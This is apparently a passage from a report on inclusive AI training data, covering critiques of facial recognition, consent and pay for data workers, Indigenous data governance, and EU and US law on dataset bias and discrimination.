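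Hassein's answer depends on who uses facial recognition. Half of American adults were in a police facial recognition database, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, argues that no technology under police control will hold the police accountable or benefit Black people, so he sees no reason to help the state recognise members of his community. He suggests that being hard to recognise may give them a temporary advantage. He proposes that people demand a ban on police use, develop ways to fool the software, and build technology that their own communities design and control.

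Inaccurate software can give people a temporary advantage only when it misses matches, because a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect. The British police software produced far more false matches for Black women than for white people at most settings. Leaving it unchanged would have protected nobody from surveillance and exposed Black women to more wrongful suspicion. This weakens the case for tolerating bad software, but not the case for a ban, which would prevent both kinds of error.

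Malkia Devich Cyril, the founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, made a similar argument about the Google scans. Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* quotes Cyril as saying that nobody should aim to make the technology "easier to use against people of color".

Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, extends the criticism from policing to inclusive data in general. She argues that talk of inclusion shifts the question from whether to build a system to how to improve it, which leaves a "near total absence of the word 'no'". It also makes the companies that caused the harm responsible for the remedy. They gain praise, more detailed data about their users and some protection from regulators, while still deciding which groups to recognise and on what terms.

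One of Hoffmann's examples is the dating app Tinder, which added more gender options after reports that other users were harassing transgender people. The change let people describe themselves more accurately, but in her view it also left them to manage their own safety through their settings, while the company avoided deeper challenges to its power. She describes inclusion as "an ethics of social change that does not upset the social order".

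Hoffmann says that her examples are selective and her reading is provocative, so the essay does not establish how often inclusion displaces stronger demands. Events in 2020 suggest that it does not always displace them. While she was revising the article, IBM announced that it was withdrawing from facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to the police. Earlier audits had found unequal error rates in all three companies' systems. Evidence of exclusion can apparently support demands to stop using a technology as well as demands for more data, although Hoffmann thought the long-term meaning of the announcements was unclear.

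### When being left out is worse

Leaving people out of training data can also harm them. The skin model DeepDerm missed far more malignant lesions on dark skin than on light skin, and fine-tuning it on more suitable pictures helped. A patient whose cancer the model misses gains nothing from being left out of its data. Speakers of Malagasy or Luganda likewise go without dictation and captions if nobody records their languages.

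Hassein's argument applies differently to these tools because the person the model recognises correctly is usually the one who benefits. A police search benefits the police and perhaps a victim of crime, while the person recognised may lose their freedom. The Pixel 4 is an intermediate case, because its owner benefits from being recognised, but most of the people who supplied the scans would not have been owners.

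A benign purpose is not enough to protect people, because their data outlasts it. A speech recogniser that understands African American English well could caption a lecture or search recordings of prisoners' phone calls. Whoever controls the data and the model can change the purpose later, so a promise about today's use protects people only if someone can enforce it. Control is therefore the most important difference between the cases, and the ability to refuse matters so much because it is the only control most individuals have.

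### Consent and pay

Consent is informed when people know what an organisation will collect, who will use it and what could go wrong, and can say no without losing anything they need. It is revocable when they can change their minds later. FHIBE, Sony's paid and consent-based collection of photographs, shows that a company can offer consent that is both informed and revocable. But withdrawal works much better on a dataset than on a model. A curator can delete a photograph from a dataset, but the parameters of a model already trained on it reflect all the training examples together, so removing one person's influence completely usually means training the model again.

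Fair pay is harder to define. Five dollars is very little for a face scan, but a homeless person would find a much larger sum harder to refuse, whatever the risks. Higher pay therefore cannot make up for poor information. A useful test is whether the organisation would make the same offer, with the same explanation, to people who could easily turn it down.

Labelling data can also harm the workers who do it. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time that Kenyan workers for the outsourcing company Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. The labels trained a filter to detect hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. Such a filter can make a chatbot safer for the groups that hate speech targets, but the workers had to read graphic descriptions of such things to train it, and those Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

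The Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, asked workers in several countries to investigate their own workplaces. The workers described low pay, insecure contracts and psychological harm. They were not a random sample, so their accounts do not show how common these conditions are. Dataset papers seldom help establish this, since most of those that Zhao and colleagues reviewed left out details about working conditions.

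### Control by the community

Individual consent also does not cover the rest of the group. If a few thousand people agree to supply their faces or voices, the resulting model will work better on millions of others who were never asked. Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest response to this problem, partly because outsiders have long collected their languages, bodies and knowledge without giving much back.

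The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles in 2019. The letters stand for:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples as a whole should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should govern how others collect and use it.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should show how they support Indigenous self-determination.
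- Ethics: people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The CARE principles complement an older set called FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four requirements and still be used in ways the community opposes. CARE is not law, so it binds only organisations that adopt it or sign a contract based on it.

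Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read Māori phrases aloud, producing some 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own Māori speech recogniser. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the data rather than its owner. Its licence gives access only to those who respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass the benefits back to Māori.

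This arrangement addresses much of what Hassein and Hoffmann object to. The community chose the purpose, benefits from the tool and can refuse a buyer. It probably also helped recruitment, since people had a reason to trust the organisation that asked for their voices. But a community that sets the terms for a new dataset can still have little influence over a developer that does not need the dataset. Te Hiku cannot control Māori speech that is already on the web. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio, and members of Te Hiku's team publicly criticised the company for using the language without Māori authority.

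Most projects that describe themselves as participatory give people much less power than this. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that developers mostly consulted people about limited parts of a system and seldom let them decide what it was for or whether to build it. In Amsterdam, for example, a council that represented benefit recipients opposed the city's welfare fraud model, but the city went ahead with the trial.

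## What the law requires of training data

Few communities can set terms for their data as Te Hiku does, so most people depend on the law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 directly regulates the training data of systems it classes as high-risk. These include the systems for hiring, credit, education and welfare listed in Annex III, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The United States has no comparable federal law. Its discrimination law mostly applies to a company's decisions, regardless of the data used to make them.

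### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of use. A combination of datasets can meet these criteria, so the developer of a skin model could add a clinic's photographs of dark skin to an archive that has few.

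The provider must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must take appropriate measures against any it finds, and identify gaps in the data and how to fill them. A datasheet would be a natural place to record the biases, measures and gaps.

Other duties concern problems that more inclusive data would not solve. Providers must consider their assumptions about what the data measures. Under such a rule, the developers of the US health algorithm would have had to examine their assumption that medical costs represent medical need. When providers check for bias, they must also pay special attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in the Oakland policing simulation.

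The summary at the top of the Commission's page is stricter than the law. It describes the required data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", leaving out the law's two qualifications. The summary isn't legally binding, and hardly any provider could satisfy it literally, because large datasets nearly always contain errors.

The qualifications make the article workable but vague. It does not define "sufficiently representative", list the groups to count or set a minimum number of people. If 2% of a lender's applicants belong to an ethnic minority, a representative dataset of 10,000 applicants would include 200 of them, but a test needs about 430 to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. Under the article's wording, the lender could plausibly argue that its data is representative, and a regulator could just as plausibly reply that the data's statistical properties are unsuitable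 for this group.

The invented bank at the start looked fair by one measure and unfair by another. Article 10 would require the bank to look for possible discrimination, but it also doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use.

### The technical standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission has asked them to write standards in ten areas, including the quality of datasets. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

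Only one of the standards had reached that stage by autumn 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard on quality management, or how a provider organises its work to comply with the Act. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

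Two other standards bear more directly on inclusive data. One, prEN 18284, will define measures of a dataset's representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The other, prEN 18283, deals with bias. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* presents an outline of it from June 2025, in which the entry for measures of bias was marked "help welcomed". The draft opened for public comment in October 2026.

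Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what the draft on bias would require:

1. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. It chooses a measure of bias for each risk and justifies the choice. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once.
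3. It decides how large an error it will tolerate before it runs any tests.
4. It tests the data and the system's output. Testing the effects in real use is only a recommendation.
5. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The provider has to show that its system is acceptable, which makes a large difference for small groups. Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, and a test on 200 people from each of two groups finds error rates of 7% and 10%. An ordinary significance test would not detect a difference, and a provider that presumed its system fair could stop there. But with so few people, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 7.6 points (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), so the provider has not shown that it is below 5. If a test on 2,000 people from each group found the same error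 rates, the upper limit would be 4.4 points and the system would pass. This rule gives providers a reason to recruit more people from small groups for their tests.

It is much weaker if the provider can choose a generous tolerance. With a limit of 10 points, the same system would pass after a test of only 200 people from each group. Napolitano points out that most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance, and that only the authorities will see the bias profile. Someone rejected by a hiring model will have no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted.

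The people affected also have little influence on the standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up several delayed drafts, including those on datasets and bias. If the public consultation on a draft is positive, they can publish it without a final vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They will address comments from the consultation in the next version. A disability organisation that objects to the draft on bias might therefore see no change in the first edition, which providers could already be relying on.

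A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, that the public could not find out who sat on the committee drafting the standards, which interests they represented or what they had said at meetings. The complaint is persuasive because the committee's decisions are partly political. Deciding how large an error gap a provider may leave involves judging whose mistakes matter, and statistical expertise alone can't settle that. The Ombudsman took up the issue with the Commission on 27 November (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

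### Using sensitive data to find bias

A lender cannot compare its errors for Roma and other applicants unless it knows who is Roma. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids using special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They do not include sex or age, so a lender can usually compare its errors for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules.

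Guessing people's ethnicity from their surnames would probably not avoid the prohibition. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, belongs to the special categories too. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and it suits a paid collection such as FHIBE. It suits a lender less well, because applicants may fear being denied the loan if they refuse, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

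The AI Act therefore created a further permission, originally in Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation justifies the permission by calling the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest", which is one of the grounds for an exception under the GDPR. A provider of a high-risk system may use special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

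- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
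- The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

A provider should find it easier to justify using real data for testing than for training, because synthetic data is a poor substitute in a test. The sample-size formula could also help the provider show necessity. If a test needs 430 people from each group, the provider has a good reason to record the ethnicity of about that many people, but little reason to record it for all its customers.

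Some of the conditions make it harder to check for bias. The ban on access by other parties could prevent a hospital from pooling records on ethnicity with other hospitals or giving them to an independent auditor. Deleting the data protects people if the provider is later sold or suffers a breach. But a model that is fair today can become unfair when its users or settings change, and the provider would then have to collect the same information again.

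Article 4a also extends the permission to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, called deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This matters because only the hospital that uses a model has the patients needed to check whether it is still fair there. The regulation's example is a tool that scores applications for public permits. Under this extension, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and all six conditions apply. The EUR-Lex text states that this part of the article creates no obligation to look for bias, so an organisation that does not want to measure its error gaps can leave the permission unused.

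### Objections from privacy and disability advocates

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the amendments on 20 January 2026. The Commission had proposed to require only that the use of sensitive data be "necessary". Both bodies accepted that correcting bias can justify such use, but wanted to keep the stricter test. They also wanted clear limits on extending the permission beyond high-risk systems, so that companies could rely on it only where bias might do serious harm.

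Lawmakers restored "strictly necessary" throughout. They were less strict about the limits, since "negative impact on fundamental rights" could describe many systems. The regulators' caution is reasonable, because a company can use a list of customers' ethnic origins to discriminate as easily as to test for discrimination. The safeguards depend on somebody checking that the company follows them, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had deleted such a list.

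Disability advocates have reason to worry about both exposure and being left out of data. In a 2024 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, Ariana Aboulafia, Miranda Bogen and Bonnielin Swenor argued that datasets often omit disabled people or define disability too narrowly. They called for better data, with privacy protected and disabled people involved in collecting it. Such data depends on disclosure, and many disabled people have good reasons not to tell an employer or insurer about a condition.

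Pseudonymisation also protects disabled people less well than members of large groups. A record without a name may still identify someone if it includes a rare condition, an age and a small town. A company could avoid this by merging all disabilities into one category, but the average would hide, for example, that a video interview system works well for wheelchair users and badly for people who stammer. Article 4a gives the company a legal basis for recording the finer categories, but people may still have no reason to trust the company with them.

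### When the European duties begin

Providers may use the permission in Article 4a now, but they do not yet have to meet Article 10. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Commission may also limit parts of Article 10 for some products if existing safety law protects people at least as well.

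A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could release a hiring model in November 2027 and sell it to employers for years without ever showing that its training data was representative. The rule may even discourage providers from retraining their models on more inclusive data, because they would then have to meet every requirement if regulators treated the retraining as a significant change.

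### Colorado's retreat

Among US states, Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers would also have had to tell their customers how they had examined their training data for possible bias.

The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general had also said he would not enforce the act that summer while a replacement bill was pending. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also led work on the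 original act, which he now called "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law is due to apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an organisation to tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, a loan or a home. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. They can then ask the organisation to correct wrong personal data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have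 a person reconsider the decision.

The developer only has to describe the categories of training data it used, as far as it knows them. A description such as "job applications and performance reviews" might well be enough, although it doesn't show how many of the applicants were women or whether the reviews were fair. The right to correction also excludes predictions and scores. An applicant can correct an error in their years of experience, but not a score that is too low because the model learned from biased labels.

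Individual notices are a poor way to find discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and a gap between groups appears only when somebody compares many. The law tries to make human review meaningful by requiring a trained reviewer who looks at the primary evidence and does not simply accept the software's output. The rule is sensible, but the experiment with recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany gives little reason to expect that reviewers will notice a biased system.

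Colorado preserved its older discrimination law. Neither using software nor complying with the new act is a defence against a discrimination claim. A court can divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract generally cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

### Federal policy

Disparate impact is the US term for roughly what European lawyers call indirect discrimination. The federal government has largely stopped pursuing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

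Another order, also from December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name, on the ground that banning algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. That can happen if the original predictions are accurate and a developer distorts them to equalise outcomes. The objection does not fit cases like the health-cost algorithm, where the correction made the scores a better guide to who was ill.

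Neither order changes the statutes. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against workplace discrimination, and only Congress can remove it. Workers can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and the money themselves.

### Workday and the limits of a balanced dataset

The best-known lawsuit of this kind is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. In 2023 he sued the company in federal court in California, claiming that its software disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

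Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software company could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it their usual task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. These rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the software discriminates.

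In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the worker first has to show that a particular practice disadvantages a group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked as well. Age claims fall under a different statute, which lets the employer defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

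The make-up of the training data is not a defence at any of these stages. Suppose a company trains a model on equal numbers of older and younger applicants. The model then recommends 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 180 of 1,000 older ones, so the older group's selection rate is 60% of the younger group's, below the four-fifths mark. The balanced data might help explain the gap or show that the company meant no harm, but the company would still have to justify the result. A model trained on unbalanced data may be lawful if it selects both groups at similar rates or if its criteria predict good work.

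Even balanced results may not satisfy the law. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test to decide which employees to consider for promotion. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of the white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates and argued that the overall result was fair. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test, because the law protects each person whom a discriminatory test excludes. An employer that uses a biased model for a first screening therefore can't rely on correcting the totals at the interview stage.

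US law also restricts how a company can repair its model. Since 1991 Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out separate hiring thresholds for groups defined by these traits. Better labels or more varied training data are safer remedies, because the company can score every applicant by the same rule. It is less clear how courts would treat training methods that weight examples by race or sex.

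European discrimination law also covers outcomes, and it applies whether or not the AI Act's duties have begun. Napolitano describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job advertisements on Facebook. In France, women accounted for 93% of views of an advertisement for preschool teachers but only 6% of views of one for mechanics, although the advertisers had not chosen a gender. In 2025, the Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both found that Facebook's algorithm distributed job advertisements in a discriminatory way. Meta rejected the French finding, arguing that the algorithm simply looks for the people most interested in an advertisement.

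A company can strengthen its legal position by testing its model's outcomes for bias. California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims. Courts can consider the quality and recency of the tests, their results and the company's response. A company that tests its model, finds a large gap and does nothing may therefore have created evidence against itself.
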